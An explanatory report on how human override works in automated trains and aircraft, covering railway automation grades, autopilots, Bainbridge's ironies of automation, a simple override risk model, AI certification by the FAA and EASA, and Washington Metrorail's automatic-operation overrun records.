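# Human Override in Automated Trains and Aircraft, and Who Is Liable When It Is Not Used

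## How people and machines share control of trains and aircraft

A person overrides an automated system by cancelling or replacing its commands. A metro driver does this by hitting the emergency stop while the train runs automatically, and an airline pilot does it by pressing the autopilot disconnect button and steering. If the person then keeps controlling the vehicle by hand, that is a takeover. A takeover can also begin when the automation fails or reaches its limits and hands control back.

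Railways and airlines have used automation for decades, nearly all of it partial. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) starts from the idea that designers automate particular tasks rather than the whole aircraft. An airliner may be able to land automatically in fog but not taxi automatically to the gate. Trains are also automated by task, so railways rate their automation function by function.

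### The Grades of Automation

The railway scale runs from GoA1 to GoA4, with GoA0 below it for trains that a driver runs purely on sight. An international standard for urban railways lists the jobs involved in running a train and assigns each one, at each grade, to staff or to a technical system. The table condenses two versions of this list. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reprints one in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), and Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research body, gives a plainer description.

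| Function | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a safe route and keeping trains apart | System | System | System | System |
| Starting | Driver | Driver gives the command | System, sometimes after an attendant's check | System |
| Driving and stopping | Driver, within limits the system enforces | System | System | System |
| Doors | Staff | Driver or system | Attendant or system | System |
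| Watching the track | Driver | Driver | System | System |
| Emergencies | Driver | Driver | Attendant | System, control-room staff or both |

The sources disagree about who controls acceleration and braking at GoA2. The British regulator's printed table assigns both to staff, while Europe's Rail and *Automated Metros* (Klemenz and Norrenbrock, 2014), a guide by two railway consultants, assign them to the system. The second reading is better, because a GoA2 train whose driver did the braking would hardly differ from a GoA1 train.

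A GoA2 driver sits in the cab, starts the train, and then mostly watches. A GoA3 train has no driver at the front, but an attendant aboard may work the doors and can drive if something breaks. London's Docklands Light Railway runs roughly this way. A GoA4 train needs no staff aboard, although people in a control centre supervise it and talk to the passengers.

The largest jump is from GoA2 to GoA3, where nobody has to watch the track from the front of the train. Metros mostly rely on barriers to keep the track clear instead of detecting obstacles. According to *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026), which introduces test data for train-mounted cameras, fenced track and platform doors allow a driverless metro to assume that the line ahead is clear. UITP, the international public transport association, counted 60 cities with at least one GoA4 line at the end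 of 2023, up from 13 in 2000 (*Global Metro Figures 2024*, 2025). Those lines made up 11% of the world's metro length.

Main lines have level crossings, trespassers, animals and fallen trees, and GoA4 has made little progress there. Europe's Rail has written a specification that adds to the GoA2 design a perception component to watch the line and a module to respond to incidents as the driver would. One pilot train has run with the prototypes on a Czech branch line. Drivers also notice things outside their formal duties. Posner and Dazer (2026) point out in *A System for Train Condition Monitoring and Structural Health Assessment of Rail* that cameras, radar and lidar detect objects well but are poor at establishing whether the train has hit one, which a person in the cab would usually feel.

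### Driving the train and protecting it

On a railway, "automatic" can refer to two separate systems. One is automatic train operation (ATO), which drives the train. It accelerates the train away from the station, holds a speed that suits the timetable and stops at the right spot on the platform.

Automatic train protection (ATP) applies the brakes when a train exceeds a speed limit, but does not otherwise drive it. The signalling sets a point on the track that the train must not pass, and ATP continually calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop before that point. In the simplest case, a train that brakes at a steady rate *a* with a distance *d* left has a limit of *v* = √(2*ad*). If it can brake at 1 metre per second squared, the limit is 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with 200 metres left and 10 metres per second (36 km/h) with 50 metres left. Real systems lower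 the limit further to allow for gradients, slippery rails and the delay before the brakes take effect.

ATP does this whether a person or ATO is driving, so it catches the driver's mistakes on a GoA1 train and ATO's failures on an automatic one. Engineers can therefore concentrate their strictest safety proofs on ATP and accept a somewhat less dependable ATO. ATP cannot detect a person or a boulder on the line because it acts on signalling information and has no view of the track. At GoA1 and GoA2, the driver watches for these obstacles.

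### An airline flight, phase by phase

An airliner normally has two pilots. One flies, by hand or by setting the automation, while the other monitors, works the radio and reads the checklists. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a whole route. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, adjusts engine power to hold a speed or a climb setting. The crew choose the targets for both systems by turning knobs on a panel or by entering a route into the flight management computer before departure.

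The crew taxi to the runway by hand, using a steering tiller, pedals, brakes and thrust levers. For take-off, a pilot commands power, and the engine controls bring it to a value the crew calculated beforehand. The pilot keeps the aircraft straight with the pedals and raises the nose at a precalculated speed. Manufacturers have tried automatic take-off, but airline crews still fly the take-off themselves. They raise the landing gear and flaps by lever and commonly engage the autopilot within the first few thousand feet.

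From there until late in the approach, the automation usually does the flying. Air traffic controllers repeatedly assign new heights, headings or speeds, and a pilot must enter each change into the autopilot. In the cruise, the pilots track fuel and weather, decide whether to go round a storm, and check that the aircraft is doing what they intended. During the descent, they decide when to slow down and when to lower the flaps and landing gear. The autopilot can follow the radio beams of an instrument landing system towards the runway, but on most flights a pilot disconnects it during the last part of the approach and lands by hand.

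Autoland keeps the autopilot engaged past the point where that pilot would have disconnected it. The autopilot follows the beams down to the runway. Close to the ground, a radio altimeter triggers the flare, in which the nose rises to soften the touchdown, and the autothrottle brings the engines back to idle. On many types, the system then keeps the aircraft on the centreline as it slows. Crews use autoland mainly in fog. It requires suitable ground equipment, two or three autopilot channels in the aircraft, wind within set limits and pilots trained to use it, who watch throughout and stand ready to abandon the landing and climb away.

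The FAA classifies automated tasks by what they leave the pilot to do. "Assistive" automation only helps the pilot. "Supervised" automation performs the task while a pilot monitors it and can take over. "Alternative" automation needs no monitoring while it runs, though it may not work in all conditions. "Autonomous" automation gives the pilot no way to do the task. An airliner's autopilot is supervised. Much of what a GoA4 metro does between stations would count as autonomous, at least for anyone aboard.

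### Override in both directions

Automation can also override people. If a driver approaches a red signal too fast, ATP applies the brakes, and the driver cannot release them by applying power. Railways let drivers isolate faulty ATP, under procedures that usually involve the signaller and a low speed limit. Door interlocks are stricter. On a GoA4 train with an obstructed door, the Office of Rail and Road wants the equipment to block any command to move, whether it comes from the automation or a person.

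The counterpart in aircraft is flight-envelope protection, which is designed to keep the aircraft within the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it flies safely. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers that move the control surfaces, so designers can program the computers to carry out only part of a command.

In normal operation, a pilot cannot use the sidestick to bank an Airbus fly-by-wire airliner beyond 67 degrees or to pull more than about 2.5 times the force of gravity, and holding the stick fully back will not take the wing past its stalling angle. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the control wheel pushes back beyond about 35 degrees of bank and the column grows heavier as the aircraft nears a stall, but a pilot who applies enough force can override this resistance.

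The argument for Airbus's approach is that in a sudden emergency a pilot can quickly call on the aircraft's full performance without stopping to judge where the limit lies. Boeing's approach lets pilots exceed the limit, on the argument that designers cannot foresee every emergency and that bending the airframe may sometimes be better than hitting the ground. The two approaches differ less in practice, because Airbus's protections switch off in stages when sensors or computers fail, and a pilot can then stall the aircraft like any other.

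### Stopping a train and keeping an aircraft in the air

A train in trouble can usually stop, and once it has stopped, most of the danger has gone. The British rules for GoA4 therefore require a train to brake automatically if it detects a derailment or an obstacle. After a stop for an obstacle, an authorised person must record the suspected cause and how it was resolved before the train may continue. But a burning train should not stop in a tunnel, so when a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, the controllers direct the train to the next suitable stopping place.

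Most of the human work comes after the train has stopped. Someone has to calm the passengers, lead them along the track if necessary and get the train moving again. The Office of Rail and Road allows three ways of recovering a failed GoA4 train: a qualified person can board it and drive slowly from a console, an operator can drive it remotely with a clear view of the track, or another train can retrieve it. It also requires an evacuation plan at least as effective as having staff on board. Klemenz and Norrenbrock judge that a driver or attendant does not make the system itself more reliable or safer, but could make passengers considerably safer in an emergency. Most of this work can wait some minutes for a person to arrive, and little of it requires quick reactions.

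An aircraft has no such resting state. During the take-off run, the crew can choose to stop only up to a speed called V1. Above it, the remaining runway may be too short, so they take off even if an engine has just failed. After that, a person or an automated system has to fly the aircraft to a landing, whatever the emergency. If the autopilot disconnects because its sensors disagree, a pilot has to take over within seconds and be able to fly by hand. According to the FAA, pilots deal with failures and conditions that neither the designer nor the airline anticipated, and their proficiency in a task depends on how often they perform it.

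Emergency autoland is aviation's closest equivalent to a train's emergency brake, but an aircraft has to do much more to reach safety. A passenger can activate the system by pressing a button, or it activates automatically when the pilot stops responding. It then selects an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. Regulators have approved it for small aircraft, with a single pilot in mind. AirPro News' *EASA and FAA Certify Safety Autoland for Pilatus PC-12 PRO* (2026) reported in September that the European and American authorities had certified Garmin's version on the PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop. A month earlier, Ryan's *Phenom 300EV Earns Triple Certification* (2026) had described its approval on a light business jet.

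### Conventional automation and learned systems

The machines that now drive trains and fly aircraft are mostly conventional automation, not AI in the current sense. Engineers specified what the autopilot or ATO should do in each condition, and the software follows those rules, whereas a learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. People often overlook this difference when they say that drivers and pilots are still needed because AI cannot yet judge well enough under uncertainty.

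Neural networks are difficult to certify by the usual method. Under that method, engineers start from what the aircraft must do, break that into requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, and show that every lower requirement serves a higher one. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that a neural network may consist of thousands of numerical weights, and engineers cannot trace any one of them to a requirement. The agency distinguishes learned software, which engineers train and then freeze before it enters service, from software that keeps learning in operation, which it regards as a research topic.

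The boundary between hand-written rules and machine learning is not always obvious. According to the roadmap, machine learning produced the risk models in ACAS X, the newest family of systems that warn pilots of an impending collision and tell them how to manoeuvre. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a different process, in which engineers built a mathematical model of how two aircraft might move, then used an optimisation method called dynamic programming to score every possible instruction in every situation. The system looks up the best-scoring instruction in the resulting table, which is enormous. This process involves neither hand-written rules nor training on data. The paper's account is safer to rely on than the roadmap's because it sets out the actual procedure.

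The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the table in compressed form. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested a safeguard on simplified versions of the table. Their best network designs gave the right answer for at least 97% of entries. They stored the exceptions in a small conventional table that the software searches first, so the combined output is correct at every point on the grid they checked. This method works only because a complete list of right answers already exists, and there is no such list for what a camera might see on a railway line.

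In aviation, each function is graded by how serious its failure would be, from level A (potentially catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted machine learning into the existing approval methods up to level C, for selected uses such as reading runway signs. The standard methods are not enough for levels A and B.

The rules for higher levels of automation are still drafts. In 2023, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, was already applying its AI guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions. It proposed its first general AI rules in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that they were still unfinished in September 2026. The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is also still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG 114*, the working group responsible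 for it, has set a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA (2026), written for Asian and Pacific regulators, listed AI assistance to aircrew among the uses "being explored".

Railways are further behind than aviation. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that railways lack the standards needed to certify AI for safety-critical functions, and cites aerospace as a sector where engineers already use it under explicit requirements. That overstates aerospace's progress, given the state of the European drafts. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) reports that rail companies have so far applied AI mostly to maintenance, scheduling and diagnostics. So conventional automation does nearly all the automatic driving and flying in certified passenger service. Spotting obstacles on open track is the railway job that most clearly calls for a learned system,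 but drivers still do it on most main lines.

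## Theoretical reasons for and against keeping an override

The software that drives automatic trains and flies airliners can mostly handle only the situations its designers could specify and write rules for, which leaves the rest to the driver or pilot. This is a reason to keep an override, and it does not depend on the software using machine learning.

### Cases the designers did not foresee

The FAA, for example, relies on pilots to handle unanticipated conditions. Designers base automation on assumptions about the aircraft, the pilot and the flying conditions, and real flights occasionally fall outside them. The pilot then has to cope using whatever controls and information the aircraft offers. The FAA adds that working out what has gone wrong can be very complex.

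If the designers missed a case, the software has no rule for it, but the pilot probably has no procedure or training for it either, which weakens the argument for an override. The pilot does have general knowledge, though. Someone who has never met a particular fault may still recognise the smell of burning, ask a colleague, or try something that worked on another aircraft.

The person's general knowledge matters less when one safe response covers most surprises. On a fenced metro, stopping the train is usually a safe response, so designers do not have to list every odd event in advance. This helps explain how GoA4 metros spread without software that exercises judgement. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. For tasks the FAA classes as "autonomous", where the pilot cannot step in, it requires automation that responds appropriately in all possible operating conditions.

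### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how partial automation affects the person left in charge. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argues that designers who consider operators unreliable want to eliminate them, but designers also make mistakes, which cause operating problems. Operators are still left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. These form an arbitrary collection, usually with little support, and consist of watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

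Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, but after long enough spent monitoring may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as beginners do. This also makes the fault harder to diagnose, because the operator cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from the process or from their own clumsy correction. Yet takeovers tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they call for more skill than usual.

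Mental skills fade too. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never be able to learn the same way. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Operators in manually run plants came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but someone who has to take over in a hurry must act without it.

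Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of monitoring in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

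If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and from more information than a person can, the person checking it cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If engineers automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should settle whether the computer is right.

The most successful automation rarely needs anyone to intervene, so its operators get the least practice and may need the most training, which Bainbridge calls perhaps the final irony. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, where that is impractical, regular simulator sessions. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies instead of set responses. Written procedures can't cover unknown faults either,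 yet employers train operators to follow them and then rely on the operators' own judgment when the procedures fall short.

Mark Young, an inspector at Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, applies similar reasoning to railways in *Automation and mental workload*, published by the European Union Agency for Railways. He argues that a person with too little to do loses some capacity to pay attention, and that the loss shows only when demand suddenly rises. In one of his examples, a London Underground driver on an automatically driven train had a door fault after a long quiet spell, bypassed the safety interlock and left the station with ten doorways open. Young also cites research showing that conscientious monitoring is hard work, so boredom is only part of the problem.

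Bainbridge also cites evidence that automation can help people perform better. In one experiment, people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better overall with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot planned more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, apparently because they did not also have to steer. Her paper explains why the chance of a successful rescue may fall as automation improves, but measuring the size of that effect requires experiments on takeover.

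### When an override lowers the risk

A person with an override can rescue a failing system or interfere with one that is working. A simple model shows how these effects trade off. It uses four quantities, and all the values below are invented:

- *a* is the chance per journey that the automation makes a dangerous error.
- *d* is the chance that the person recovers from such an error.
- *f* is the chance that the person overrides by mistake on a journey with no such error.
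- *h* is the chance that a mistaken override causes an accident.

In the model, every dangerous error becomes an accident if there is no override, so the risk per journey is *a*. With an override, the risk is *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*fh*. The first term covers errors the person fails to correct, and the second covers accidents the person causes.

Suppose *d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.0001 and *h* = 0.001. Mistaken overrides then cause about 100 accidents per billion journeys. If *a* = 0.000001, the automation makes 1,000 dangerous errors per billion journeys. The person prevents 600 accidents and causes 100, reducing the total from 1,000 to 500. If the automation is ten times better, with *a* = 0.0000001, the person prevents only 60 accidents and still causes 100, so the total rises from 100 to 140.

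The two risks are equal when *ad* = (1 − *a*)*fh*, which gives *a* = *fh*/(*d* + *fh*). With these values, the crossover is about 0.00000017, or one dangerous error in 6 million journeys. The override lowers the risk if the automation errs more often than that and raises it if the automation errs less often. Skill fade reduces *d* and moves the crossover up:

| Chance of recovery (*d*) | Accidents per billion journeys if *a* = 0.000001 | Accidents per billion journeys if *a* = 0.0000001 | Crossover value of *a* |
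|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 1,000 | 100 | n/a |
| 0.6 | 500 | 140 | 0.00000017 |
| 0.3 | 800 | 170 | 0.00000033 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 190 | 0.000001 |

The model can also reproduce Bainbridge's final irony. If engineers halve the error rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000005, but the person gets so little practice that *d* falls from 0.6 to 0.1, total accidents rise from 500 to 550 per billion journeys.

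Designers can also reduce *h* by limiting what an override can do. If a train's only override is an emergency stop, a mistaken stop usually causes only a delay. With *h* at 0.00001 and *d* back at 0.6, the crossover drops to about 0.0000000017, so the stop button is still worth keeping even when the automation is far better. An unnecessary takeover of an aircraft is more dangerous because it puts someone who has misread the situation in control. Flight-envelope protection reduces that danger but does not remove it.

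The model understates the value of keeping a person aboard because it assumes *a* would be the same without one. Drivers and pilots also do jobs that nobody has automated. If an airline removed the pilot, its automation would have to take on those jobs, and *a* would probably rise. The model also keeps *f* constant, which is unrealistic and may overstate the person's value. Bainbridge quotes an earlier researcher's observation that people left most of the work to a computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy. If the same holds in cockpits, mistaken overrides will cluster at the moments when they can do the most harm.

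### Whether there is time to intervene

The chance of recovery also depends on how much time the person has. If a train is travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second) and the driver takes 2 seconds to react to an obstacle, the train covers 44 metres before braking begins. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes another 247 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate). The driver therefore has to see the obstacle at least 291 metres away to stop in time.

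If a curve or fog limits the view to 200 metres, the train is still doing about 49 km/h when it hits the obstacle. A system that reacted in half a second would shorten the stopping distance by only 33 metres, so the train would still hit the obstacle. The train covers most of its stopping distance while braking, so a camera in the cab is little better than an alert driver unless it sees further. To prevent the collision, the railway would have to slow the train to about 65 km/h, fence the line or put sensors beside the track. An inattentive driver who takes 5 seconds to react needs 358 metres to stop.

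Bainbridge based the choice between a human and an automatic response to a failure on the time available. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. A person can handle a shutdown if the process can safely run on for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic and reliable, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. When the time available is between these extremes, a person can gain time with a response practised until it is almost automatic, such as a pilot's emergency drill. An aircraft at cruising height usually leaves pilots time to think after the drill, but one close to the ground may not.

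### Why learned systems are hard to approve

Learned systems can handle some unforeseen cases because nobody has to write a rule for each one. An image-recognition network trained on many pictures of fallen trees can recognise a tree that matches none of them exactly. But it is hard to know beforehand which unfamiliar inputs the network will get right. A network trained mostly in dry weather may misclassify reflections on wet rails, and may do so with high confidence. The problem is worse for rare events, because the training and test data may both contain few examples of them.

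EASA similarly says that a learned system's performance depends heavily on its data, that the system may be sensitive to a change in operating conditions, and that its users may trust it too much or too little.

Testing cannot easily show that an automated system's error rate is very low. If a system has an error rate of *p* per journey, the chance that it completes *n* independent journeys without an error is about e^(−*pn*). That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* faultless journeys, testers can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

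To show that automation's rate of dangerous errors per journey was below the crossover of 0.00000017 in the model above, testers would need about 18 million journeys without such an error. At 1,000 journeys a day, that would take 49 years. If one error occurred, they would need about 28 million journeys in total. Aviation regulators commonly expect a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. After any important software change, testers would also have to ask whether the earlier hours still counted.

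Successful demonstrations are weak evidence about rare failures. AirPro News' *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (2026) reported a journey of 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina in which the safety pilot aboard made no control inputs. A system that failed once in a thousand flights would very probably have completed the journey too. Simulation can test millions of journeys, but only with events that someone thought to simulate or that the simulator can generate.

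The same statistical limit applies to conventional software. Nobody tests an autopilot for 3 billion hours before approving it. Engineers rely mainly on tracing the software to its requirements. They cannot do that with a neural network's weights, so they have to rely more on testing.

EASA wants to replace some of the missing evidence with what it calls learning assurance. In guidance issued in March 2024, it asked developers to show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will work, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well on data it has not seen. Developers also have to define those conditions in advance. A claim limited to those conditions is easier to check, but someone or something must recognise when the aircraft has left them.

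### How the FAA and EASA approach automation

The FAA presents its September 2025 framework as a starting point for discussion with industry. Under its guiding principles, safety assessments should be stricter for riskier operations, companies should be free to propose their own forms of automation, and regulators should use existing rules where they can. Designers should limit the number of modes and settings and give pilots the information and controls to manage unforeseen conditions. Designers and airlines should then monitor flights for conditions nobody anticipated.

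The agency also admits that traditional assessments of system failures do not account for the range of ways pilots behave, and that no method currently exists for deciding which skills pilots no longer need. Both gaps affect the override model. A regulator who cannot estimate how pilots will respond to a failure cannot assign a reliable value to *d*.

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. The table combines the levels in EASA's 2024 guidance with Level 0 from its 2026 description.

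| EASA level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information with no link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Supports a person's understanding or decision | Decides and carries out every action |
| 2 | Can choose and carry out actions | Oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Monitors remotely as a safeguard |
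| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Has no part in the operation |

The override therefore marks the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. It also affects responsibility, because EASA says the person remains accountable at Level 2, whereas accountability at Level 3 will need fresh thought. Bainbridge's objection applies especially to Level 2, where someone could have full formal power to override a system but too little practice or information to use it. EASA recognises this, warning that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggesting that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

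EASA's 2024 guidance calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming", but the FAA asks designers to avoid the words "teaming" and "assistant". It argues that automation is a tool and that treating it as a person misleads pilots about what it can do. The FAA has the better case, since a pilot who thinks of the automation as a colleague may expect it to notice when something seems odd.

EASA's 2024 guidance also limited where learned software could be used. The agency would initially accept supervised learning, in which the system learns from labelled examples, only outside the two highest levels of safety criticality. It would accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only for even less critical uses. EASA said it would revisit these limits as it gained experience.

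EASA is already exploring operations with nobody present, though its rules for AI that people can override are moving slowly and remain unfinished. The proposal of November 2025 covers Levels 1 and 2. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, was also still to come. Meanwhile, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its guidance in June. The draft, which was open for comment until 12 August, extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

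### Learned systems now heading for the cockpit

The learned systems closest to approval mostly advise or warn a pilot. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first European approvals to cover warnings that an aircraft may run off the end of a runway, followed by detection of other aircraft. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, describes Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses cameras to detect hazards and help pilots avoid collisions. A failure to warn can still be dangerous, but the pilot continues to fly the aircraft and can ignore a false warning.

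Merlin Labs, a Boston company, has a more ambitious system, the Merlin Pilot, intended to fly a single-engine Cessna Caravan turboprop from take-off to touchdown. *Civil & Military Certification Programs* (Trank, 2024), a presentation by the company's certification manager, describes the design. Motors move the aircraft's existing controls and power lever, while software handles navigation and radio communication. At the time, Merlin expected approval in New Zealand by the end of 2025.

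It missed that date. AVweb's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* reports that New Zealand's aviation authority completed its third software review of the flight-control computer and the communication system in August 2026. Reviewers examined whether Merlin had tested the software against its requirements. The system has not yet received final certification. The article mentions machine learning only in the communication system, which interprets air traffic controllers' speech and composes replies. The most autonomous civil system of this kind may therefore fly mainly by conventional control and use machine learning to understand speech.

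That component could still cause an accident, because it can turn a spoken height, heading or speed into a command for the flight controls. A conventional check can reject an impossible height but may accept a plausible one that the system misheard. Controllers normally listen for the pilot to repeat an instruction, so if the system repeated it aloud, the controller on the ground would have a chance to catch the mistake and would be the person best placed to intervene.

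Merlin may fly without a crew sooner in its military work. *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations* (Ryan, 2026) reported plans for an uncrewed demonstration in Morocco. A successful flight there would not settle whether uncrewed civil flights should be approved. Trank explains that military authorities can tailor approval to a particular mission and accept a known risk, while civil certification has to follow fixed rules that protect the general public.

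### Poor judgement and unproven judgement

One argument for keeping a human override is that AI cannot judge well under uncertainty. Another is that nobody can yet show that it judges well. If a company delivered a flawless AI pilot tomorrow, the first claim would immediately be false, but the second could remain true for years while engineers gathered proof.

Much of the regulatory evidence supports the second claim. EASA excluded learned software from the most critical functions because it had little experience applying its own guidance and lacked accepted ways to demonstrate compliance. Merlin's progress in 2026 included agreeing with the New Zealand authority on what evidence its speech system would need. But performance still matters, as EASA also cautioned in 2024 that the technology might not yet be good enough to meet some of the agency's objectives. Neither claim explains much about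 today's autopilots, which use conventional software and leave judgement about unforeseen cases to the crew.

One objection to demanding so much proof is that human pilots are licensed without it. Their training, examinations and limited flying hours could never establish an error rate of one in a billion. But regulators know from long experience how licensed pilots perform as a group. Pilots also differ from one another, whereas every aircraft running the same software can have the same hidden fault.

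Waiting for proof before removing an override adds to the number of accidents if the learned system has already reached the point where the override causes more accidents than it prevents. Operators can gather evidence by letting the system fly under supervision, but when a pilot intervenes, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. Engineers can replay the event in a simulator to estimate whether the system would have recovered, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the simulator represents an event that may have surprised everyone.

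## Operating records from automated railways

A railway that runs automatic trains every day accumulates a record of what goes wrong over millions of ordinary stops. The record from Washington's metro, Metrorail, is unusually useful because the system switched from manual driving to ATO one line at a time between December 2024 and June 2025, so automatic and manually driven trains ran on the same railway during those six months. Both WMATA, the transit authority that runs the trains, and the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which oversees it, published figures during the change.

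### Washington's return to automatic driving

Metrorail opened in 1976 with trains that could drive themselves between stations. WMATA switched off this automatic train operation (ATO) in 2009, after a collision near Fort Totten station killed nine people. Investigators blamed the signalling that keeps trains apart, not ATO. But WMATA's chief executive accepts that the crash "paralyzed" plans for further automation for many years (McMurray, 2026, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*).

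ATO returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, to the Green and Yellow lines in May 2025 and to the rest of the system on 15 June. These are GoA2 trains, with an operator in the cab. WMATA wanted ATO partly to shorten trips and save money. In *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), an April board presentation, WMATA managers reported that an end-to-end trip on the Red Line had fallen from 70 minutes to 66. They expected to save about $7 million in the 2026 financial year if every line ran automatically at its design speed.

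### Stopping in the right place

Most Metrorail trains have eight cars and fill the whole platform, so they have to stop almost exactly at a marker. Stopping beyond it is called a station overrun. By 5 April 2025, automatic trains on the Red Line had made 674,249 stops, and WMATA reported that 99.97% were at the right place. The table gives WMATA's overrun counts, with daily averages added because the periods differ in length.

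| Period | Days | Red Line, automatic | Whole system, manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 32 | 84 (2.6 a day) | 24 (0.8 a day) |
| 16 January to 15 February | 31 | 69 (2.2 a day) | 24 (0.8 a day) |
| 16 February to 15 March | 28 | 46 (1.6 a day) | 25 (0.9 a day) |
| 16 March to 5 April | 21 | 13 (0.6 a day) | 17 (0.8 a day) |

The Red Line count fell by 85% from the first period to the last. Part of that drop reflects the shorter last period, but the daily average still fell by 76%.

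Manual trains made many more stops than automatic ones, so the counts in the bottom row make automatic trains look better than they were. WMATA reports 1.15 million stops a month for the whole system, or about 4.2 million over these 16 weeks. On that basis, automatic trains overran the marker about 31 times per 100,000 stops and manual trains about 2.5 times. If the stops were spread evenly, the rates in the last three weeks were roughly 10 and 2.5, so automatic trains still overran about four times as often.

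Two other differences affect the comparison. Operators drive by hand in bad weather and around track closures, so the manual trains ran in harder conditions. But WMATA raised train speeds when it brought back ATO, to as much as 75 mph according to Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*, and a faster train is harder to stop accurately. Some of the extra overruns may come from higher speeds rather than from ATO itself.

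Judiciary Square station accounted for 46 of the Red Line overruns. WMATA traced these to the newest trains, the 7000 series, which were falsely detecting the track coils that signal how far a train has to go. It stressed that the fault was unrelated to ATP.

In April 2025, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission refused to let the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) extend automatic train operation to the Green Line. Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* reported that about 38% of station overruns were by three or more cars, and that a commission official concluded the system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations". WMATA replied that only three stops in 10,000 went wrong and that, as far as it knew, no comparable agency treated an overrun as a safety event.

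WMATA's comparison of its 99.97% with 99.98% at two unnamed railways is weak because both railways have platforms two cars longer than their usual trains. A train there can overrun by one car and still have every door beside the platform. Metrorail has no such margin, and a train that overruns does not serve the station.

WMSC was also worried about people working on the track just past the platform. Its conditions, listed in *Red Signal Overruns* (2025), required WMATA to add a layer of protection for workers within 800 feet of the stopping marker, set up a formal process for reviewing overruns, and give dates for a software update. The commission approved the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May and the remaining lines on 12 June.

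Overruns continued, with 25 in the first ten days on the Green and Yellow lines, ten fewer than on the Red Line at the same stage, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025). A year later, WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) gave an average of 7.5 a day, or about two in every 10,000 stops. Before ATO returned, Metrorail had 144 overruns in all of 2023, or 0.4 a day, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024). WMATA nevertheless reports that, with ATO, the average passenger's trip has become 1.5 minutes shorter and operating cost has fallen from $13.25 to $12.38 a mile.

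### Passing red signals

A train that passes a red signal without permission could hit another train, so these events are much more serious than station overruns. WMATA told its board in April 2025 that automatic trains on the Red Line had passed no red signals since December, while there had been three such events on the manually operated lines.

Those numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion. Automatic trains made about 16% of the system's stops in this period. If every stop had carried the same risk, there would have been a 59% chance that all three events involved manual trains.

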